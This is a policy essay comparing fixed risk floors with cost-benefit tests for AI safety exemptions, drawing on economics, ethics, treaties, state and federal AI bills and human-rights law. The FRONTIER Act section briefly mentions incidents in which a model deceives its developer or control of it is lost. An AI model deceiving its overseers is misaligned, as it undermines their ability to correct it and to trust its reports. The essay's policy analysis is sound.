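Economists' main complaint about absolute limits is that a fixed limit puts a different implicit price on the same catastrophe for each applicant. Suppose two exemptions would each add slightly more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of a catastrophe. Refusing one with benefits of $2 billion implies that preventing the catastrophe is worth nearly $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Refusing one with benefits of $1 million implies a price of about $100 billion. The first price is about 2,000 times the second, but nobody thinks a catastrophe is worse because the exemption that caused it was more valuable.

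A legislature that required the same benefit per unit of risk from every applicant would get more benefit for the same total risk than one that used a fixed floor. It would refuse more exemptions that offer little benefit and grant some valuable ones that a floor blocks. Some of those might save lives, so the losses from a floor may include lives as well as money.

A floor also gives applicants a new reason to understate their risk. The developer in the invented case can report its risk honestly under pure balancing, because it passes by a factor of 200. To meet the floor, it would need an estimate one-tenth as high, and its consultants would know what figure to aim for.

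If the estimates are good, these objections are correct and a legislature should use a single price. The argument for a floor has to be that the estimates aren't good, or that a price is the wrong way to think about some risks.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

An error in the probability alone wouldn't justify the floor in the invented case. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100, a hundred times the estimate, the expected loss would be $1 billion, still less than the benefits. The size of the catastrophe matters more, because the application treated it as a single known number.

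*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, examines this problem. Its main result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns people who have too little data to tell how widely outcomes vary. Once they allow for this uncertainty, the probability of extreme losses has a "fat tail", meaning that it falls slowly as the losses get larger. Weitzman also made the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the less they have, without any upper limit. Under these assumptions, the importance of preventing a loss grows faster than its probability falls, so the expected value of protection is infinite.

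Let *C* be what people have left to consume, and let an extra dollar be worth *C*^(−η), where η > 0. With limited data, the logarithm of *C* follows a Student's *t* distribution, a bell-like curve with fat tails. The average of *C*^(−η) over that distribution is infinite, however small η is, so an analyst who reports a finite answer has cut off the tail somewhere.

The invented case has a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose the catastrophe would cost at least $100 billion. The analyst must decide how quickly the chance falls as the damage grows, and where to cap the loss. Any loss above the cap is counted as equal to it. The table gives the expected loss per year.

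| Largest loss counted | Chance falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in damage | Chance falls about threefold for each tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $56 million | $190 million |
| $1 quadrillion | $102 million | $2 billion |
| $80 quadrillion | $146 million | $18 billion |

If *r* is the largest loss divided by $100 billion, the middle column is $10 million × (1 + ln *r*) and the right-hand column is $10 million × (2√*r* − 1). The last row values everyone alive at $10 million each, a round figure in the range US agencies have used for one life.

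In the middle column, the $2 billion in benefits outweighs the harm in every case. In the right-hand column, the benefits and harm are roughly equal at $1 quadrillion, and the harm is nine times larger at $80 quadrillion. No data exist that a reviewer could use to determine which column is right, so the applicant's analyst can decide the outcome through an assumption in an appendix.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the value of the last dollar rises without limit. If the expected loss were infinite, a reviewer would also have to refuse an exemption that added a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, so the theorem can't justify a floor at 1 in 100,000. Refusing an exemption can carry a catastrophic risk too, because the delayed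 model might have helped to stop a pandemic.

When the worst cases dominate the sum, the result depends mostly on where someone sets the cut-off. A legislature can at least set it in public, before it knows who the applicants are.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is one of the best-known defenders of cost-benefit analysis, yet he partly supports precaution. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he rejects a general rule of avoiding risk, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. But he accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He also thinks it is worth giving something up to avoid irreversible harm, since that keeps options open.

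The invented case partly fits. The worst result of refusing is probably a two-month delay and $2 billion in lost benefits, while the worst result of granting is a catastrophe. But Sunstein still wants officials to consider what people lose through the precaution, and to return to weighing benefits against harms where they can estimate the probabilities. He therefore supports something like a floor when reviewers know almost nothing about the odds, but not one that holds however large the lost benefits are.

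The argument from irreversibility is that a developer can release a model after a review but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A 60-day delay is valuable if testers spend it finding out whether the model is dangerous, but not if the application sits in a queue, because the public then waits for the model without learning anything about its risks.

### People who never agreed to the risk

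Pure balancing adds up dollars without regard to who gets them. In the invented case, the developer would get $1 billion a year, and the people who might die in the catastrophe never agreed to the risk. Many philosophers think we have a duty not to use people this way, even when the total is positive.

A duty with no exceptions is hard to defend when obeying it would cause a disaster. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, hold that duties bind people unless the stakes are extreme. On this view, $2 billion in commercial benefits is far too little to justify the exemption, but the need to stop a deadly epidemic might justify it.

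Larry Alexander objects in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such threshold is arbitrary. If the duty yields at 1,000 lives, officials must let 999 people die but can act as soon as one more person is in danger. This is a real problem for a moral theory but less of one for a statute, because laws often draw arbitrary lines, and a speed limit of 70 is still useful even though 71 is about as safe.

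Small risks are a more serious problem for the argument from consent. Everyone who drives imposes a small chance of death on strangers without asking them. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people at random out of 340 million Americans. The exemption would add about 1 in 3.4 billion to each person's yearly chance of dying, which is far less than the risk they accept from their neighbours' cars. If imposing that risk without consent is wrong, it is hard to see how ordinary activities such as running a bus company could be permissible.

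The difference is probably that drivers carry insurance, which compensates for most of the damage they do. Few developers could pay $100 billion, and nobody can compensate the dead. A reviewer could therefore ask the applicant for an insurance quote. If the 1-in-10,000 estimate is right, a fair premium would be $10 million a year plus a margin, which a developer making $1 billion could easily afford. If insurers refused to offer anything close to that, it would suggest that they don't believe the estimate, although $100 billion may simply be more than they can cover.

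Together, these arguments support a floor where the probabilities are guesses supplied by the party that benefits and the loss is too large for anyone to repair, though none of them makes a floor more accurate than a good calculation. They don't support one for billing errors or unfair loan decisions, where regulators can count the harm and correct their mistakes. They also allow one kind of exception, for cases where refusing an exemption would itself risk a comparable catastrophe. A threshold deontologist would set the duty aside in such cases, and the security argument for subtracting the risks that a weapon prevents has the same basis.

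### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most prominent AI safety bill before Congress, uses a pure balancing test. Under the July House text, a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for independent assessments.

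The assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the developer met the benchmark. The assessments would cover models that a developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

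The definition can be read charitably as a demanding standard. The safeguards must "ensure" that benefits outweigh the risk, so a verifier who isn't sure should find them inadequate. The definition also makes verifiers weigh benefits openly, which they would do silently if the law only required "adequate" safeguards. And it avoids fixing a number that nobody can measure. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, doesn't discuss the benefit test, but he argues that the bill's greatest virtue is flexibility, because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. The Commerce Department could also set minimum requirements for assessments, and might use them to require cautious estimates.

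But the test becomes more permissive as models become more useful. Suppose a verifier compares expected values. A model with benefits of $2 billion a year could pass with almost a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, which is about 2,000 times the floor in the invented case. A model with benefits of $50 billion a year could pass with almost a 1-in-2 chance. The smallest property disaster that meets the bill's definition does just over $1 billion in damage, so the $2 billion model would pass even if it were certain to cause one every year. No sensible verifier would approve that, but the bill leaves the decision to the verifier's judgment. The most capable models, which are probably the most dangerous, will usually have the largest benefits to set against the risk.

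The comparison is also lopsided because it counts every "anticipated" benefit but only catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable and material". A developer could include the medical discoveries it hopes for, while the verifier couldn't count fraud, lost jobs or any other harm below the catastrophic threshold. The bill doesn't define benefits, so it is unclear whether the developer's profits count.

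Even an economist who dislikes floors should object to how the FRONTIER Act's test compares total benefits with total expected losses. The test has no step in which a reviewer looks for a narrower or safer option. A model with $50 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected catastrophic losses would pass, even if a filter costing $1 million could halve those losses. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the filter. So would the EU's AI Act if the system were high-risk, because providers must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

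The bill defines its standard more loosely than its supporters suggest. They tend to describe the standard as if it concerned only risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting "one public standard – the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". King writes that verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. That would be a good standard, and most readers may assume the bill contains it.

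The bill gives the Commerce Secretary one power that doesn't depend on a model's benefits, which is to suspend or restrict the model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is closer to a floor, but it is optional, since the Secretary "may" act. It also comes late, because a model could carry a large and constant yearly risk without any particular disaster being imminent. Fathom wants the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is near.

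Some developers would escape the benefit test. King points out that verification applies only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company with nothing to sell could spend far more than $10 billion and avoid it. He recommends requiring verification when a company exceeds either threshold.

The bill's text may change. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe in Lori Trahan's rewrite include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models, but no change to the benefit test.

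### Forty small risks

A reviewer could apply a floor perfectly to every application and still let the total risk grow too large. Suppose an agency grants 40 exemptions, and each adds exactly 1 in 100,000 a year, the most that the floor allows. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^(40 × 10) ≈ 0.004

That is about 1 in 250. No reviewer decided that this was acceptable, because no reviewer ever had the question in front of them.

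An aggregate cap requires the legislature to decide how much total risk of catastrophic harm to accept from exemptions. A cap of 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, would allow ten exemptions at the floor of 1 in 100,000, or a hundred that each add 1 in a million. The developer in the invented case would have used the whole cap by itself.

Adding the probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one exemption causes a catastrophe, even if the risks aren't independent. But the sum doesn't show how many catastrophes could happen at once. Suppose all 40 exempt systems depend on the same filter, and each causes a catastrophe only if the filter fails, in which case they all do. The chance of any catastrophe in a year is then only 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 2,500 if the risks are independent. The expected number of catastrophes is the same in both cases, but with a shared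 filter all 40 happen together. If each costs $100 billion, the total is $4 trillion, and no hospital system or army is ready for 40 disasters in a week. A drafter who worries about this can also limit how many exempt systems may rely on one safeguard.

Estimates can also fail for a shared reason. If all 40 applicants used the same risk model, and its estimates were 100 times too low, each exemption would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 1 in 3. An agency can partly protect against this by requiring applicants to use different modellers, or by keeping part of the cap in reserve for errors.

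Exemptions can also be dangerous in combination. One might let a company publish a model that is good at designing proteins, and another might let an automated laboratory skip checks on its customers. Each could be fairly safe on its own. An agency that estimates the risk of each exemption as if it were the only one, then adds up the estimates, will get a total that is too low.

The total will also be too low if each applicant measures its risk against a world that already includes the earlier exemptions. An agency could then grant ten exemptions for the same dangerous capability and record hardly any risk after the first. Measuring every application against the same baseline, a world with no exemptions, prevents this. If that overstates the total because the ten models are substitutes for one another, the agency can assess the group as a single entry.

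### Caps that already exist

Existing caps on exemptions mostly avoid probabilities and count something that an inspector can check.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the chemicals on its Schedule 1, which include sarin and other nerve agents, more tightly than any others. Countries may keep small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. The Convention's Verification Annex limits each country to one tonne at any time across all its laboratories, and to acquiring one tonne in a year. A government can't get a larger allowance by describing the benefits of a promising medical project. There is no worldwide limit, so the more than 190 member countries could together hold over 190 tonnes.

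American car law allows a manufacturer to sell up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months under most exemptions from safety standards. Zoox received the maximum, 2,500 in each of two years, after NHTSA found its vehicle as safe as an equivalent one that met the waived standards. That limit is generous for Zoox, whose whole fleet was 105 vehicles in the month it received the exemption, according to The Straits Times. The cap applies to each manufacturer separately, so ten companies could put 25,000 exempt vehicles on the road in a year. It therefore limits the damage one bad design can do before the regulator notices, but not the total risk from all exempt designs.

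The limit is set by statute, so NHTSA's changes of July 2026 couldn't alter it. Hunton explains that an interim rule did widen who can benefit, by letting companies build vehicles before they receive an exemption and still have them qualify. In a letter of July 22, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps". The SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill on self-driving cars, was still pending in June. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) notes that the responsible House committee had left major self-driving provisions out of the parts of the transport bill it had passed.

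The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, provides the best example of a shrinking cap. Developed countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses", for which the treaty's members approved a set number of tonnes. Applicants had to show that they had no feasible alternative and that someone was working on one. American critical-use exemptions fell from more than 9,000 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 tonnes in 2016, and then ended. The requirement to look for alternatives probably helped, though farmers also had better substitutes by then. But the phase-out never covered fumigating goods for quarantine and before shipment, and countries still use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for this.

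A drafter of AI law could likewise limit the number of exempt models, the number of users each may have or the computing power that exempt systems may use. These are only proxies for risk, and ten exempt models can be more dangerous than a hundred others. But an inspector can count models, and an applicant can't hire a consultant to argue the count down. A limit on the count, alongside a cap on estimated risk, would give some protection if the estimates were wrong.

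### Sharing out a cap

Once a cap is full, an agency has to refuse applications that would have passed if judged alone. It needs a rule for choosing which applications to grant, and the easiest is first come, first served. That favours companies with large legal departments and encourages them to apply early for exemptions they may never use.

The agency can get more benefit from the same risk cap if it ranks applications by benefit per unit of risk. Suppose a drug-discovery model would bring $500 million in public benefits and add 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, while a hospital scheduling tool would bring $100 million and add 1 in 1,000,000. The hospital tool has a fifth of the benefit but adds a tenth of the risk, so it should go first. The agency would rank only applications that have already cleared the floor, and no benefit can enlarge the cap. It would have to compare applications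 in rounds, perhaps every three months, which is slow for urgent cases. It could hold back a tenth of the cap for emergencies between rounds.

An auction would spare officials from estimating benefits, because companies would bid what an exemption was worth to them. But those bids would reflect profit, so a university with a more useful project would lose. Ranking and auctions both also reward applicants for understating their risk, since a lower estimate either improves an applicant's ranking or reduces how much of the cap it has to buy. The agency therefore has to estimate the risk itself, or have someone independent do it, before it compares applications.

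Exemptions have to expire under any method, or the first ten holders will keep the cap full indefinitely. An agency also has to count exemptions that nobody applied for. If a law excludes research or military systems from its scope, those systems add risk just as waivers do, but that risk won't appear in any application. The legislature would have to estimate it and subtract it from the cap before the agency grants anything, and might find that the exclusions already fill the cap.

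## Whether a floor stays fixed when exemptions are bargained

A floor limits risk only while it stays fixed, and people who negotiate exemptions can weaken or remove it in several ways. They can trade it away before the law passes. They can keep its wording but change what it means, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to do in 1985 when it let cost influence what counted as "undue" risk. They can leave the floor alone but exclude the most dangerous activities from the law. Or they can keep it until it first becomes a serious burden to them, and then repeal it or stop applying it.

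Even a legislature that cares only about the public can have good reason to promise a fixed floor and later have good reason to break that promise.

### A promise worth making and worth breaking

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of houses on a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once enough people have built houses, protecting them is the better policy. People expect this, so they build despite the announcement.

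An AI developer can reason the same way. Suppose a release without certain safeguards would breach the floor, and the developer must decide whether to build those safeguards before it knows how firmly the legislature will hold to the floor. The numbers below are invented. The public's score of 2 in the last row includes a deduction for the risk of catastrophe.

| What happens | Public | Developer |
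|---|---|---|
| Developer builds the safeguards | 8 | 3 |
| Developer skips them, legislature refuses an exemption | 0 | −2 |
| Developer skips them, legislature grants an exemption | 2 | 5 |

Once the developer has skipped the safeguards, the public gets 2 if the legislature grants the exemption and 0 if it refuses, so the legislature grants it. The developer knows this, so it skips the safeguards and gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get by building them. If it had expected a refusal, it would have built them to get 3 rather than −2, and the public would have gotten 8 instead of 2.

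The legislature can do better if more applications are coming. Suppose that after each one there is a chance *d* of another, so the expected number of later applications is *d*/(1 − *d*). If the legislature refuses today, later developers build their safeguards and the public gains 6 each time. If it gives in once, nobody believes it again. Refusing costs 2 today, so it is worthwhile when:

6*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2

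That is true whenever *d* is more than 0.25. But a government that expects to lose the next election may not care about later applications, and an emergency can increase the loss from refusing. If *d* is 0.8, the legislature expects four more applications, and its reputation is worth 24. It would refuse an exemption if refusing meant a loss of 2, but not if the public needed the exemption so badly that the loss was 50.

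### The case for an escape clause

Trade negotiators have the same problem. A government that has promised low tariffs may later have to choose between keeping its promise and saving an industry whose workers could vote it out. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled this choice as a repeated game in which governments can't predict how strong domestic political pressure will be. They found that an escape clause, which lets a government break its promise temporarily and stay in the agreement if it accepts a penalty, can make the agreement easier to reach and longer-lasting.

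The escape clause works only if the penalty for using it is set correctly. In the game above, the legislature loses 2 by refusing an exemption in an ordinary case and 50 by refusing one in an emergency. If the penalty is 1, the legislature will use the clause every time. If it is 30, the legislature will break its promise in an emergency, because it would lose only the 24 that its reputation is worth. With any penalty between 2 and 24, the legislature will keep the promise in ordinary cases and use the clause in emergencies. Developers can still believe the promise afterwards because the legislature took the penalty.

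Rosendorff and Milner's argument rests on a model, but there is some evidence that governments behave this way. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries able to use anti-dumping duties, a common way out of tariff promises, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs.

On this theory, some legislatures won't adopt a floor that has no escape clause, others will write one so narrow that it never matters, and those that adopt a strict one will abandon it in the first serious emergency.

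The 1997 landmine treaty fits the prediction fairly well. It bans anti-personnel mines, allows no reservations and has no emergency clause, but a country at peace can leave with six months' notice. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine couldn't leave while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Around 160 countries remain, most of which have no hostile army on their border. An escape clause might have kept the five in the treaty, with mines only along one frontier, but it might also have let many more countries use mines without leaving.

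The theory is less convincing for a catastrophic-harm floor. Trade partners can compensate each other for a broken tariff promise and restore the old tariff in a few years, but nobody can compensate for an epidemic or reverse it that way. The theory also doesn't require every clause to have an escape. Exemptions already allow escape from the deployment rule, so far fewer cases should create pressure to break the floor, mainly those where refusal is itself dangerous.

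### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which came close to writing a floor into state law. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. The ban made no exception for useful models, although a judge could have considered usefulness when deciding what was unreasonable.

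Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to amend it. The amendments lowered the threshold for catastrophe from 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50, but removed the ban on deployments that risk one. Instead, developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. The maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

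Hochul's stated reason was consistency with California, whose SB 53 requires much the same disclosures and also has no ban. She said New York's law built on California's and gave developers a common benchmark while the federal government did nothing. President Trump had also just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend as part of an emerging standard. The sponsors kept one requirement stricter than California's. New York developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

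California had dropped the same kind of ban a year earlier. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them. Legislators left the ban out of their second attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

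In both states, the negotiators kept the definition of catastrophe and the paperwork but gave up the prohibition. The word "unreasonable" probably made the prohibition easier to give up. Developers could argue, with some justification, that they could not know in advance which releases a court would call unreasonable, and the sponsors had no number to cite in reply.

### Live facial recognition in Europe

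The European Union's ban on live facial recognition changed in a different way. It is still in the AI Act, but with exceptions.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or catch people suspected of serious crimes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove these exceptions and extend the ban to everyone. Its members argued that people lose their anonymity in public once cameras can identify anyone who walks past. National governments wanted the exceptions back. They asked how a minister would explain to the parents of an abducted child that the police had the means to look for her but weren't allowed to use it.

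In December 2023 the governments got most of what they wanted. The final Article 5 restores all three kinds of exception, but Parliament's negotiators got conditions in return. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when the police must request approval within 24 hours. The suspected crime must be on a list of 16 and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Commission had proposed a list of 32 and a threshold of three years. A country may use the exceptions only if it passes a law allowing them. Parliament also won bans on several other practices, including the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

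An absolute ban was therefore a successful opening position for Parliament. The final text is stricter than the Commission's, and it might not have been if Parliament had started by offering exceptions. But the final text doesn't set a floor, because the police are exempt when they have a strong enough reason.

The rules are also looser for police who record a crowd and identify people in it afterwards than for police who identify people live, and article 2(3) excludes systems used only for national security. These less-noticed boundaries may matter more than the exceptions the negotiators fought over.

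### Promises by AI companies

Company safety policies are easier to change than laws because a company can amend its own policy without asking anyone. Anthropic's changes to its policy over three years show a clear direction.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It said it might loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly enough to threaten imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version added an exception that was easier to meet. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its model would add little to the risk. It would have to admit publicly how high the overall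 risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

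This is a serious argument. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, a pause costs a company its revenue and influence and may prevent no harm. But it was just as true in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and Anthropic promised anyway, when its models were far from the level at which it would have to. The promise became expensive to keep as the models improved, which is how time inconsistency would look from outside. (On the day the new version took effect, Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits cost it one customer's business, while a pause could have cost it its place in the industry.)

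OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, explicitly allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

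The design resembles the one Rosendorff and Milner describe, since having to announce an exemption discourages casual use. But in a trade agreement, other governments can challenge a country that uses the clause without good cause, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met its own conditions. The last condition also seems hard to fail. If OpenAI need only be a little safer than the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for everyone with a clause like this. Suppose four companies each promise to stay slightly safer than the worst of their rivals, and a fifth releases a model with no safeguards. All four could then drop almost all of their own safeguards without breaking their promises.

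### The FRONTIER Act from June to November

The bargaining over the FRONTIER Act is easier to follow because its sponsors published two full texts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on June 4 and introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act on July 23.

| Provision | June draft | July bill |
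|---|---|---|
| Test for acceptable mitigation | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The same |
| Who needs an independent assessment | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
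| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

Most of the argument was about state laws. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte defended a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The technology industry agreed. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA had estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that state attorneys general would share in enforcing the federal standard, so it would still be enforced if Washington failed to act.

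Opponents worried about what would happen if the federal rules were weak or late. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court to strike down state measures. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes similar objections from progressives in Trahan's state. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

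The July bill answered part of this criticism by displacing fewer kinds of state law, but it would displace them permanently. It was also aimed at the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out that these laws would be displaced immediately, while the market for independent verifiers would take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported the bill but asked, as quoted by Capitol Releases, that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Displacing them sooner could leave a period with no floor, even if both the old and the new law had one.

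Less prominent changes affected what the government would learn. In the June draft, a "critical safety incident" included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a failed safeguard counts only if another listed event also happens, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of the model's weights or loss of control. The July text did add cases in which a model deceives its developer. But it would no longer count a filter that stopped working for a week without anyone exploiting it, and reviewers most lack evidence about near misses like this.

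*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the loss of the whistleblower provisions, which it considers the best part of the June draft. The July bill would still let employees report an incident, but it wouldn't protect their jobs if they did. The bill also made the Commerce Secretary's emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so no one else in the federal government can step in on those grounds if the Secretary decides not to act.

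November's elections then changed the balance of power, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. On November 19 Trahan released the outline of her rewrite, which would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. She was ready to go ahead without Obernolte, probably because she could expect a better deal in January than he could offer in December.

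The benefit test hardly changed during the negotiations. Its wording is almost identical in the June and July texts, and reports of the November outline mention no change to it. The parties fought hard over which government would regulate and how many companies the law would cover, but apparently not over how much risk of mass death to allow from a useful model.

The White House's scepticism of strict requirements on companies influenced the bargaining too, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The White House also showed that a government can weaken state rules without passing a law. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican lawmaker's AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act while xAI and the Justice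 Department were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast notes that no court had yet ruled, and that the privacy group EPIC thought the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, plans to introduce it again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. Under that division, a state can't be expected to supply a floor against catastrophic harm if Congress leaves one out.

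### Rights that no emergency can suspend

AI laws are too new to show whether a floor can last for decades, but human rights law has a longer record. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend many rights in a war or other public emergency, but not the bans on torture and slavery. Lawyers call rights that cannot be suspended non-derogable, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar list of them.

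The ban on torture also forbids governments from sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of it. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi to Tunisia, where a military court had sentenced him in his absence to 20 years in prison for terrorist offences. The British government joined the case to support Italy. It argued that judges should weigh the risk to a person facing deportation against the danger that person posed to everyone else, and that when national security was at stake, the person should have to prove that ill-treatment was more likely than not.

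The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that the two risks can't be weighed against each other, because how dangerous a man is doesn't affect how likely he is to be tortured. A floor-first test rests on the same reasoning. The second argument is more useful to a drafter, because it would have left the ban untouched and changed only the standard of proof. Italy could then have deported a man who faced a 30% chance of torture without weighing that risk against the danger he posed.

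The Supreme Court of Canada had taken a different view in *Suresh v. Canada* (2002). Manickavasagam Suresh was a refugee from Sri Lanka whom the government accused of raising money for the Tamil Tigers. The court said that Canada should generally refuse to deport people to face torture, but it left open the possibility that "exceptional circumstances", which it never defined, could justify it. Suresh got a new hearing. In 2006 a federal judge refused to send Mahmoud Jaballah, whom the government considered a security threat, to a country where he risked torture, finding that his case wasn't exceptional. So the exception did not lead to routine deportations, but the government could still argue for it in each new case, which *Saadi* had ruled out in Europe.

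European governments looked for other ways to deport suspects. A defender of floors would welcome some of these, because they show how a floor that nobody can outweigh gives applicants a reason to make their plans safer. Britain couldn't argue that Abu Qatada, a radical preacher, was too dangerous for the ban to protect, so it negotiated with Jordan to reduce the risk. It got assurances about his treatment, and then a treaty to keep evidence obtained by torture out of his trial. He left in 2013, and a Jordanian court later acquitted him.

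Italy broke the rule in June 2008, about three months after the *Saadi* judgment, when it deported another man, Essid Sami Ben Khemais, to Tunisia although the court had told it to wait. The court ruled against Italy the following year, but by then he was in a Tunisian prison.

Data on more countries are also discouraging. Richards and Clay (2012), in *An Umbrella with Holes*, compared governments' respect for non-derogable rights inside and outside declared states of emergency from 1996 to 2004. They found that designating a right as non-derogable did not reliably protect people during an emergency. The data can't show how governments would have behaved without that designation, and countries that declare emergencies are often violent already. But they do show that a drafter shouldn't assume officials will comply because the law allows no exception.

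Governments have recently pushed to narrow the definition. In May 2025, nine European countries signed an open letter arguing that the court had stretched the Convention too far in migration cases. In December, 27 of the Convention's 46 members signed a statement that accepted the absolute ban but wanted the court to limit "inhuman or degrading treatment" to the most serious cases, so that governments could make proportionate decisions about deporting foreign criminals. Their complaint was reasonable, since the court has applied these words to matters such as prison conditions and medical care, which the public may not associate with torture. But if proportionality decides what counts as inhuman, the government's reasons for deporting someone affect whether the ban applies, which is the same defect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1985 rule had.

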